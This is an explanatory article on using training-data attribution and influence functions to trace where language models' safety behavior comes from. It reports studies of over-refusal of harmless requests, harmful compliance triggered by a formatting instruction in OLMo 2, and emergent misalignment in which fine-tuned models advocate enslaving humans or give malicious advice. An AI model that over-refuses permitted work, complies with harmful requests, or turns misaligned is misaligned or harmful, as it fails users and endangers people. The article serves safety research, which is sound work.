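# Training-data attribution as evidence for where a language model's safety behavior comes from

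## What training-data attribution is and what it is asked to show

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, then train it further to answer requests. Researchers have used attribution to study how language models learn facts and grammar, and more recently to study safety behavior, meaning what a model does when harm is possible, such as refusing a request, complying with it, deceiving the user or giving dangerous advice.

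A model that refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests in a test may have learned something close to a principle that it should not help people do harm. It would then also refuse a new kind of harmful request in unfamiliar words. It may instead have learned to associate certain words with refusal, in which case it will refuse harmless requests that contain those words and answer harmful ones that avoid them. Or it may have learned the form of the test, which usually consists of short requests with nothing attached. An evaluator who sees only the 98 refusals cannot tell which of these the model learned.

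Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which complied with 80 to 86% of the harmful requests in three benchmarks, and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards it complied with between 0 and 1.4% of the harmful requests, but it also refused about 96% of a set of school math problems, up from none. (The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a crude method, but one unlikely to explain so large a jump.) They argue that harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and that training links refusal to that wording too. To check this, they rewrote the training requests to remove the harm. For example, breaking into a filing cabinet to steal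 documents became opening the cabinet legally and securely. Even when the harmless examples carried most of the weight in training, the model refused 71% of these rewritten requests, compared with under 4% before training. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) places such results in a line of findings, going back to 2018, that classifiers rely on surface cues.

The form of a safety test can also mislead. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, refused plainly worded harmful requests but sometimes complied when a harmless formatting instruction followed, such as "no more than 50 words". It complied with one such request about 7% of the time. Standard safety tests miss this because they pose the request on its own. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) similarly criticizes benchmarks of excessive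 refusal for judging each prompt separately, which cannot show whether a small rewording changes a refusal to compliance or the reverse. An evaluator can add rewordings and formatting instructions to the test, but only those that somebody thinks of. Attribution instead looks for the training data from which the model learned to refuse.

### The counterfactual definition

What would the model do had this example, or this group of examples, been absent from its training data? Attribution rests on that question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked it of image classifiers in nearly the same words: "what would happen if we did not have this training point". To answer it one needs a number that stands for the behavior, for instance the probability that the model gives to a particular refusal. That number is the query. The influence of a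 set of examples S is then a difference between two models:

influence of S = query (model trained on all the data) − query (model trained on all the data except S)

If the probability of the refusal is 0.98 with 500 particular examples in the training data and 0.90 without them, their influence is 0.08, meaning they made the refusal more likely. A negative value means they made it less likely. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so readers need to check the sign convention before interpreting a ranking. Training results also depend on chance, through the model's starting values and the order of the examples, so a strict definition averages over repeated training runs.

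The influence of a group can differ from the sum of its members' influences. Suppose the training data contains ten thousand nearly identical refusals. Each has an influence near zero because removing it alone changes almost nothing, yet removing them all might end the behavior. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list missed group effects among the objections to removing examples one at a time. This objection is especially relevant to refusals, which developers tend to teach through many similar examples. Group influence is also harder to estimate. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group can change the model substantially, which makes approximations designed for small changes less accurate.

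Some attribution methods estimate the effect of changes other than removing an example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, ask what would change if a sequence were added to the training set, and other methods give an example slightly more weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found that removing examples and reweighting them produced different rankings in a small image-classification model where they could compute the answers exactly. A claim about "the most influential examples" is therefore incomplete without the behavior being measured, the assumed change to the data, and how the model would be retrained after that change.

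*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes removal as the "gold-standard" definition of attribution and computing it exactly as infeasible. For example, one training stage of OLMo 2 uses 378,341 examples, so testing each by removal would mean running that stage 378,341 times. Practical methods instead estimate the result, most often with an influence function, a formula applied to the trained model without retraining it.

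### How training turns examples into behavior

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, software feeds the model a piece of text, has it assign probabilities to what comes next, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the words that actually followed. The gradient of the loss shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would alter the loss. The software shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with the next text. Each example adjusts a model that earlier examples have already shaped, so after many steps no parameter belongs to any one example, and nobody can simply look up the origin of a behavior in the finished model.

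Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a broad corpus. The later stages, together called post-training, shape the assistant that people use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with the answers it should give, including refusals. Preference tuning takes two answers to the same request and pushes the model toward the accepted one and away from the rejected one, often using direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward signal reinforces the good ones, so some of its training data did not exist before training began.

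The data for these stages often come from other models. Xiao and Aranguri describe how OLMo 2's developers built its preference-tuning data by drawing answers from a pool of 20 language models and having OpenAI's GPT-4o grade them. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted one, and another answer, chosen at random, became the rejected one. In some pairs, the accepted answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses it.

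### Emergent misalignment

Much recent attribution work concerns emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, according to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a model on insecure code and found that it then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on subtly wrong medical, legal or financial advice has the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment also arises in reinforcement learning and in models that never had safety training.

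The effect is broad, but only some answers turn harmful. In the four open models that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on bad advice, between 17 and 35% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned by their measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as "broad (yet uneven)" across questions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

### Origin in a stage, a dataset or an example

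A claim that a behavior "comes from X" can be about a training stage, a dataset or particular examples. Each version needs different evidence, and showing one does not establish the others.

To attribute a behavior to a training stage, researchers compare the model saved before that stage with the model saved after it. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 almost never complied with harmful requests, with or without the formatting instruction. After preference tuning with DPO, it complied far more often when the instruction was present. The behavior therefore appeared during preference tuning, though pretraining may well have contributed to it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* starts with a similar question, whether post-training had accidentally encouraged misaligned behavior that Claude showed in tests.

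Testing a claim about a dataset's effect requires two models that differ only in that dataset. Vetter and colleagues trained two versions of each model, one on harmful advice and one on sound advice from the same field. The versions trained on sound advice gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time. So the harmful content mattered, and further fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment in the other versions.

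Individual training examples may matter very unequally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and got misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Leaving out a random fifth barely changed the rate. Leaving out the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and leaving out the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. All 5,900 examples were bad advice, so a label of "harmful" could not have distinguished the more influential examples from the less influential ones.

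A fifth of 5,900 is still 1,180 examples. Xiao and Aranguri likewise ranked all the preference pairs and tested the top 30,000 together. Deleting them lowered the rate of harmful answers in their test to 2.9%, and swapping their accepted and rejected answers lowered it to 1.7%. These results are strong evidence about groups, but they do not establish what any single pair did. A developer who presents one striking training example as "the cause" needs more evidence.

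### Causing a behavior and resembling it

Searching the training data for text that resembles a behavior is the easiest way to look for its origin, but that text may have had little to do with the behavior. Vetter and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that drove emergent misalignment in their models, then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each evoked those patterns. The top-ranked documents were full of villains, domination and manipulation, which made them seem a likely source of an "evil" assistant. But when the researchers fine-tuned models on these documents, reformatted as answers to requests, misalignment reached at most 4.6%, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on requests and answers that another model had written from the same documents produced more misalignment. In the coherent run with the most misalignment, 10.8%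 of answers were misaligned and 5% were incoherent.

The villain stories may still be a cause. Fine-tuning on a thousand documents is different from removing them before pretraining, which the team could not do. They call their attribution correlational, and they had to search a substitute corpus because the models' pretraining data is not public. The experiment does show that resemblance alone is not enough to infer cause.

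The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and looked at facts, such as which country has Paris as its capital, that a model learned only when the relevant sentences were in its data. Fewer of the most influential sentences named both Paris and France, or the equivalent pair for other facts, than one would expect. K-FAC was the most consistent overall of the three influence methods they compared, yet on average only 19% of its ten highest-ranked sentences named both, while 66% named just one. Some of those sentences may have helped, since a model can do well using only how often a name appears. Others may be errors of the method. We can't tell which from the ranking alone, and the same problem applies to a list of training examples that supposedly taught a model to refuse.

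### Explaining a behavior and predicting from it

A correct attribution can be used to explain a model's behavior ("the refusal came from these examples") or to predict it ("so the model will also refuse in situations nobody tested"). Safety arguments usually depend on the prediction.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes how influential training examples might show whether a model has learned a general concept. If a model answered by splicing together pieces of its training text, the influential examples should express nearly the same thought as the answer. If they share only a theme with it, that is a sign that the model has acquired a more general concept. The same reasoning could apply to refusals. If a model's refusals trace back to examples about bombs that all use the word "bomb", we should worry about how it will respond to a request about poison.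 We should worry less if they trace back to examples of many kinds of harm, worded in many ways.

The argument assumes that the model will keep applying what it learned in the same way when conditions change, which attribution does not establish. The situations that matter most for safety are often out of distribution, meaning different in kind from those in the training data. Retraining can confirm that certain examples produced a refusal on the test, but not that the model will also refuse in other situations.

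Emergent misalignment shows that researchers can know exactly which data changed a model's behavior and still be unable to predict how far the effect will spread. In the original case, the data was a set of insecure code examples, and few people would have predicted that training on it would lead a model to give advice on enslaving humanity. Attempts to strengthen refusal run into a milder form of the problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used influence scores to choose training examples and rewrote their answers as refusals. The retrained model refused more on several safety benchmarks, so the chosen examples were worth changing, but it also refused more harmless requests.

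### From robust statistics to safety behavior

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far unusual data points can shift an estimate, where Hampel introduced them in 1974. Koh and Liang, who credit Cook and Weisberg's work of the early 1980s, brought them to neural networks in 2017. By 2020 researchers were using them on language tasks to expose accidental patterns in training sets, as in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. The method was hard to scale, and before 2023 the largest models it had been applied to had 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied it to a model with 52 billion, but they computed influence only for pretrained models and left fine-tuning to future work. The discovery of emergent misalignment in 2025 gave researchers an obvious fine-tuning effect to study. In 2026 Xiao and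 Aranguri traced harmful compliance to preference data, Paulo and colleagues graded bad advice by its effect, and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* examined refusal, on the grounds that it matters for safety and responds to even small amounts of fine-tuning data.

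## Choosing the behavior to measure and the training stage to search

Computing a training example's influence on refusal requires a measure of refusal that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, which a count of refusals does not. Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer and refuses 98 of 100 test requests. A tiny change to one parameter usually leaves every answer the same, so the count stays at 98, but occasionally an answer changes and the count jumps. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so gradient-based methods can't use it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in tracing how models learn grammar, where a model either prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair or doesn't. It replaces this yes-or-no result with a difference between probabilities. Work on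 safety behavior uses that solution and several others, and the choice affects which training examples rank as most influential.

### The log-probability of one response

The simplest query takes a request x and a refusal y and measures how probable the model finds that refusal:

q(θ) = log p(y | x) = sum over t of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's parameters and yₜ is the t-th token (a word or a piece of one) of the refusal. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole response, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The query needs no judge and very little computation. The software must score the response after the same prompt that produced it, because a different prompt would change the probabilities. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* made the measure less dependent on one response by averaging it over the tokens of each answer and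 over 300 queries. In its main experiment, most of these queries were questions that a model should decline to answer because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false.

A model can refuse in many ways, but this query measures only the wording it contains. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* measured refusal by the log-probability of the words "I can't" in a small Llama model, which refused about 63% of harmful prompts. The log-probability was low even for prompts that the model did refuse. In one experiment, the best cutoff between refusing and complying was a predicted log-probability of about −28, or a probability below one in a trillion. Such a number may still help to rank prompts, but it is not the probability that the model will refuse. The team also put "I can't provide this." in front of the refusals in its training pairs so that they matched the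 query, but a developer's real training data will not be so uniform.

Attribution for a single response also favors training text that shares its words. The gradient of the sum above adds up one gradient per token, and the tokens that express the refusal get no extra weight. In the invented refusal "I can't help you forge a passport, but your embassy can replace a lost one within a week," most of the tokens concern passports and embassies. A travel guide that explains how to replace a lost passport would push many of the same parameters in the same direction, so it could score highly without teaching the model anything about refusing. A refusal to help with poison might have taught the model a good deal about refusing, but it could score lower because it shares only the opening words.

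In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions how to take revenge on someone. It recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech in passing. They traced this one answer with an ordinary influence function and grouped the influential training data by theme. The leading themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, none of which explains why the model encouraged violence.

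### A refusal minus a compliance

Comparing two responses to the same request removes some of this noise:

q(θ) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(compliance | x)

A positive value means the model assigns a higher probability to the refusal. A training example that makes both responses more probable by the same amount, perhaps because it covers the same topic, leaves the difference unchanged. Sindlinger and colleagues take the difference after scoring, by subtracting an example's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. The two procedures give the same result if the gradients aren't rescaled, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

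The cancellation works best when the two texts differ only in the property of interest. Such pairs can be found in grammar. For example, Dai and colleagues use "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Refusals and compliant answers usually differ in other ways too. If the refusal is two sentences long and the compliant answer is a page of numbered instructions, the query also measures a preference for short answers without lists. An analyst can reduce the problem by matching length and layout and by using many pairs, but some of it will remain.

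Dai and colleagues also changed how much each pair counts. They used the loss −log σ(m), where m is the difference in log-probabilities and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model gives both sentences the same probability (m = 0) and less than 0.01 when it gives the correct sentence a much higher one (m = 5). The query therefore depends mostly on pairs where the model doesn't strongly favor the correct sentence. This is useful for finding data that could strengthen a weak refusal. The plain difference is better for tracing the origin of a firm refusal, which the weighted version would almost ignore.

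When the training data consist of preference pairs, the query can use the same loss as training. Xiao and Aranguri did this in the gradient-based method they compared with their own. They paired 150 harmful responses with harmless ones, labeled the harmful response in each pair "accepted", and computed the gradient of the DPO loss on each pair. A training pair scores highly if its gradient points the same way, meaning that training on it would push the model toward the harmful responses and away from the harmless ones.

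### Sampled responses weighted by a judge

The model's own answers can replace the responses that a researcher would otherwise have to choose. Paulo and colleagues drew 10 completions for each of 44 prompts from a misaligned model and had another model, Qwen 3 32B, score each one from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). They then subtracted the average score for that prompt. In its simplest form the query is

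q(θ) = sum over prompts i and completions k of (sᵢₖ − s̄ᵢ) × log p(yᵢₖ | xᵢ)

where sᵢₖ is the score of completion k and s̄ᵢ is the average for prompt i. Scores above the average become positive weights and scores below it become negative ones. The scores stay fixed while the software computes the gradient.

An invented case shows why the subtraction matters. A user asks how to get into a neighbor's locked shed, and the model gives three answers whose scores average 5. Training example A is an article about garden sheds, and example B is a refusal to help with a burglary. The last two columns show how much each answer's log-probability would change if that example had slightly more weight in training.

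| Answer | Score | Centered score | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and suggests asking the neighbor | 9 | +4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Asks whether the neighbor has agreed | 6 | +1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Explains how to cut the lock at night | 0 | −5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Example A, the article about sheds, changes the query by 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. Example B, the refusal, changes it by 4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0 − 5 × (−0.1) = 1.7. With the raw scores as weights, A would have changed the query by 3.0 and B by 2.7, which would have ranked the irrelevant article first. A query made only of the first answer would have given 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so the article would have seemed two-thirds as important as the refusal.

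The query value increases as the model behaves better, because 9 means "aligned" on this scale. Tracing misalignment therefore requires reversing the sign before reading the ranking.

Up to a constant factor, the gradient of this query estimates how the judge's average score on newly sampled answers would change with the parameters. If the judge gave 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, that average would be the refusal rate. So among the queries built from responses, this one comes closest to what a safety test measures.

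This method works poorly when a model behaves very consistently. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, every centered score is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. For example, if a model refuses a request 98% of the time, ten samples will all be refusals in about 82% of cases, and a judge that only records refusals will give them all the same score. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem because their misaligned models gave a mix of good and bad answers. An analyst studying a reliable refusal would need many more samples, or would have to write a compliant answer by hand and go back to using a pair of answers.

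Centering also removes only what the answers have in common, so if the harmful ones tend to be longer, the query still reflects length. Centering doesn't correct the judge's mistakes either. Qwen's scores correlated at about 0.9 with GPT-4.1-mini's, but that doesn't show that either model would agree with people.

### A concept inside the model

A query can also bypass the wording of responses. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations, and researchers have found that many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Given such a direction v and the activations a(x) at one layer, the query is

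q(θ) = v · a(x)

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, so the result is large when the activations point along v. The activations depend on the parameters, so the query has a gradient. Kowal and colleagues used this query to trace "evil" and sycophantic behavior. In the revenge example, switching to it changed the topics of the retrieved training data from tax relief and food to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

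The analyst defines the behavior in advance, and no single answer decides what counts as an instance of it. In tests on four fine-tuning datasets, Kowal and colleagues found that the concept query was better than an ordinary influence function at choosing which data to remove. Outside the medical-advice dataset, the scores from the two methods correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both used gradients and the same kind of curvature correction. An attribution report that omits the query has left out something that can reorder most of its list. (Simplified versions of the concept query avoid gradients altogether and cost far less.)

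This method depends on v representing the intended behavior. A direction labeled "harm" might be active both when a model gives harmful advice and when it recognizes a harmful request and refuses. Researchers can check a direction by adding it to the activations and observing what the model does. Xiao and Aranguri built theirs from the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless responses. Adding it to the OLMo 2 checkpoint from before preference tuning raised compliance from 0 to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction attached, but had little effect on harmful requests without one. This is good evidence that the direction can produce this particular behavior, but not that the model normally relies on it.

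### Separate prompts for building and testing

Every query uses particular prompts, and their incidental details affect the ranking. If every prompt mentions bombs, text about bombs will tend to rank highly. Deleting that text may change little beyond the model's answers to those prompts, but a test on the same prompts would make the deletion look successful. The result should therefore be tested on different prompts from those used in the query.

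Dai and colleagues split their sentence pairs at random, using 5,826 to compute influence and keeping 18,416 for testing. They made the test set larger because detecting effects that may be small takes more pairs than estimating an average gradient. When they retrained models without the most influential sentences, leaving aside direct examples of the grammar in question, accuracy on the test pairs fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. The ranking had therefore captured something beyond the pairs used to build it. However, the test pairs contained the same types of sentence as those pairs, so the result provides little evidence about new types.

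A harder test draws the two sets from different sources. Xiao and Aranguri built their query from 150 prompts written by a language model and tested it on 120 prompts from conversations with real users. Paulo and colleagues mostly built their query from the same questions they tested on. As a check, they rebuilt it from 22 of the 44 questions and got similar results, but they still tested on all 44, so half of the test questions had also been used to build the query. In a more informative check, they built separate queries from questions about the model's worldview, everyday relationships and physical danger. Each query's ranking was also useful for the other two groups, and only slightly better for its own.

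A query about refusals also needs harmless requests, because one that measures refusal only on harmful prompts will favor data that makes the model refuse everything. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tentatively attributes the extra refusals of harmless requests to the breadth of its safety query. One remedy is to take the log-probability of refusing a harmful request and subtract the log-probability of refusing a similarly worded harmless one. Training data would then score highly only if it helped the model tell the two apart.

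### Comparing checkpoints to find the stage

After choosing a query, the analyst has to decide which training data to search. The natural place to start is the stage in which the behavior appears. To find that stage, the analyst gives the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the model's checkpoints, which are copies saved between stages.

For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and sampled answers from the checkpoints before and after preference tuning, with and without a harmless formatting instruction. They kept the 150 prompts that produced harmful answers only when the later checkpoint was given the instruction. This separates the effect of preference tuning from the effect of the instruction. Comparing only the later checkpoint's answers with and without the instruction would have revealed the weakness but not when it arose.

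Prompts selected because they show a difference between checkpoints will exaggerate it, which is another reason to test on separate prompts. On the 120 prompts from real users, the later checkpoint complied in 7.6% of its answers. A near-zero rate at the earlier checkpoint is more reliable when the sample is larger. If none of 100 answers to a prompt is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a behavior that seems to appear during a stage may have existed before it at a rate too low to notice.

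Comparing checkpoints also requires access that few people have. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because, they say, it is the only recent and competitive open model family whose developers release both the post-training data and the intermediate checkpoints. For most commercial models, only the developer can make this comparison. An outsider judging the developer's claim would need to know which checkpoints it compared and on which prompts.

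### Carrying influence back to pretraining

A behavior can appear in one training stage even though much of its content comes from an earlier one. Paulo and colleagues describe one explanation of emergent misalignment in which fine-tuning on bad advice activates or strengthens a harmful persona that the model had already learned. This would fit with the finding that about 5% of the bad-advice examples were enough to produce roughly the full rate of misalignment. If this explanation is right, both stages are causes, but a search of the fine-tuning data could find only the bad advice, not the earlier text from which the model learned the persona.

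Tracing a fine-tuned model's behavior to its pretraining data is harder because that data affected the model only indirectly, by shaping the pretrained model from which fine-tuning started. One shortcut is to compute the influence of pretraining examples as if the fine-tuned model had been trained on them. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates their influence through both stages.

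They need a mathematical link between the two models, and they get it by assuming that fine-tuning kept the parameters close to where they started. Formally, they treat the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft as the values of θ that minimize

fine-tuning loss(θ) + (α/2) × ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where θ_pt are the pretrained parameters and α sets the penalty for moving away from them. If the pretrained parameters had been slightly different, the minimum would have shifted too. The influence of a pretraining example z is then, apart from its sign and a constant factor,

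∇q(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇loss(z, θ_pt)

Here ∇ is a gradient, I is the identity matrix, and H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the two stages, which describe the curvature of the loss. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left, starting with the gradient of the pretraining example, computed on the pretrained model. The inverse of H_pt converts this gradient into the shift that would occur in the pretrained parameters if the example had slightly more weight. The next factor converts that shift into a shift in the fine-tuned parameters. Multiplying by the gradient of the query gives the change in behavior.

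The penalty was added afterwards, and nobody fine-tuned the models with it. To check whether it was reasonable, Bao and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions. Each model's parameters had moved by at most 8% of their pretrained size, and the penalty would have added only about 1% to the final fine-tuning loss. This supports the approximation, but a small change in the parameters can still have a large effect on behavior. Paulo and colleagues note that other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment by training a single, very small adapter, a set of extra parameters attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed.

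Bao and colleagues tested the method on facts, not on safety behavior. They asked a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters questions such as where a person was born, then checked whether the method ranked the sentences stating the answer highly. The two-stage formula did better than both the one-stage formula and keyword search when the damping, a constant added to the curvature so that it can be inverted, was small enough. With more damping, its advantage over the one-stage formula mostly disappeared. They described even the best results as "far from perfect retrieval".

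They also traced a three-billion-parameter model's claim that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies, but it contradicted the claim, stating that they are not a tradition in China and that a similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The method was also bound to return something on the topic, because it saves computation by scoring only documents that a separate search has already judged similar in meaning to the query. This filter may be sensible for facts, but the pretraining text behind a refusal or a malicious persona might look nothing like the model's answer, and the filter would then discard it before anyone computed its influence.

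A current assistant may go through several post-training stages in turn, which complicates attribution further. By the same reasoning, each stage would add another factor to the formula and another assumption that the parameters stayed close. Reinforcement learning fits the formula worst, because a different pretrained model would have generated different answers to train on.

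## Computing influence from gradients

An influence function estimates how a model's parameters would shift if one training example counted for slightly more, and how that shift would change the query. The formula is exact for simple statistical models and very small changes. Language models violate most of its assumptions, and researchers have spent much of the time since Koh and Liang's 2017 paper working out what the formula estimates for these models and how to compute it.

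### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples,

J(θ) = (1/N) × sum over i of L(zᵢ, θ)

where L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example zᵢ. Now give one example z an extra weight ε. The best parameters then depend on that weight:

θ(ε) = the value of θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives back θ*. Each example already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so ε = 1/N adds a second copy of z and ε = −1/N removes z.

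At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of ε:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. Solving for dθ/dε shows how fast the parameters move as z gains weight:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The chain rule then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the query q:

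dq/dε = −∇q(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here ∇L(z, θ*) is a column of numbers, one per parameter, that points toward higher loss on z. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a small step is enough for the gradient from the rest of the data to offset the gradient from z, and further where the loss is nearly flat. The ᵀ turns the query gradient into a row, so the product is a single number.

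A positive result means that more weight on z would raise the query. Dividing the result by N estimates influence as defined earlier, which is the query with all the data minus the query without z. Papers that describe removing an example, or giving it less weight, often omit the minus sign. The sign also flips if the query is a loss, since a higher loss means a less likely response. One way to check software is to score a training example against itself, using the log-probability of its text as the query. More training on a text should make it more probable, so the score should be positive under the convention used here.

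### A model with one parameter

Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a simple enough example to check by hand. Let the loss on each number z be ½(θ − z)². The average loss is smallest when θ is the mean, 4. If the query is θ itself, its gradient is 1. The second derivative of every loss is also 1, so H = 1.

The gradient of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the formula gives dθ/dε = 6. Removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/4, so the predicted change is 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5. The mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the actual change is 2 − 4 = −2.

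The formula predicts the effect of removing both 3 and 10 by adding their separate effects. The gradient on 3 is 4 − 3 = 1, which gives a predicted change of +0.25. Adding the −1.5 predicted for removing 10 gives a total of −1.25. The mean of the remaining values, 1 and 2, is 1.5, so the actual change is −2.5.

Both predictions have the right sign, but one is three-quarters of the true change and the other only half. The exact response to reweighting the 10 is

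θ(ε) − 4 = 6ε / (1 + ε)

and the influence function keeps only 6ε, the straight line that touches this curve at ε = 0. The denominator is the curvature that remains. With one number gone, the rest hold θ in place with only three-quarters of the original curvature, so it moves further than predicted. With two gone, half remains.

In a dataset of a million examples, removing one barely changes the curvature, so treating the curvature as fixed causes negligible error. The error can be larger when a group is removed, especially if the group supplied most of the curvature in some direction. Suppose that 100 nearly identical refusals each pull a parameter w toward 1, with loss ½(w − 1)², while the rest of the data pulls it toward 0 with a combined loss of ½w². The best value of w is 100/101, or about 0.99. The 100 individual scores add up to a predicted drop in w of about 0.01, but removing all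 the refusals would actually lower w to 0. The prediction is about 100 times too small because the calculation keeps the curvature at 101 units, when 100 of those units came from the refusals.

This kind of error can change a ranking. In the example of the mean, the formula underestimates the effect of removing any two numbers by the same factor, so the pairs stay in the right order. But a set of 100 varied training examples might supply little of the curvature in any one direction, in which case the formula would be fairly accurate for that set. The set could then rank above the 100 similar refusals, whose effect the formula underestimates, even if removing the refusals would change the model more.

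### What deep networks violate

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that it curves upward in every direction there, and that training reached that point. A bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss guarantees the first two. Large neural networks have so many parameters that many settings can fit the training data equally well. The loss is then completely flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before it converges, to save money or to avoid fitting the data too closely, so the gradient isn't zero. The loss may also curve downward in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of their contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

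Researchers make two repairs. One is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing the Hessian H with H + λI. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian multiplies its component along each eigenvector by 1/σ, where σ is the curvature, so nearly flat directions could dominate the score. Damping changes this multiplier to 1/(σ + λ). If λ is 0.01, the multiplier for a direction with curvature 1 barely changes, while the multiplier for a direction with curvature 0.000001 drops from a million to about 100.

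The other repair replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed in straight lines when the parameters change. Language models use a loss that is convex in the outputs, so G never has negative curvature. The formula in practical use is therefore

−∇q(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

where θˢ is wherever training stopped.

### The proximal Bregman response function

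These repairs also change what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified the new target, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the value of θ that minimizes

(1/N) × sum over i of Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the new outputs y and the old outputs yˢ:

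Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

This is the part of the change in loss that a linear approximation misses. It is zero when the outputs stay the same and, for a convex loss, never negative. The last term penalizes changes to the parameters, with the same λ as in damping. When ε = 0, both penalties are smallest at θˢ, so θˢ is an optimum of this objective even if training stopped early. The derivation then works as before. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that, seen this way, the repaired formula gives the exact influence for a different object, rather than just an approximation of the classical formula.

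With a negative ε, the PBRF describes making the finished model partly unlearn z while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. This differs from training a model without z from the start.

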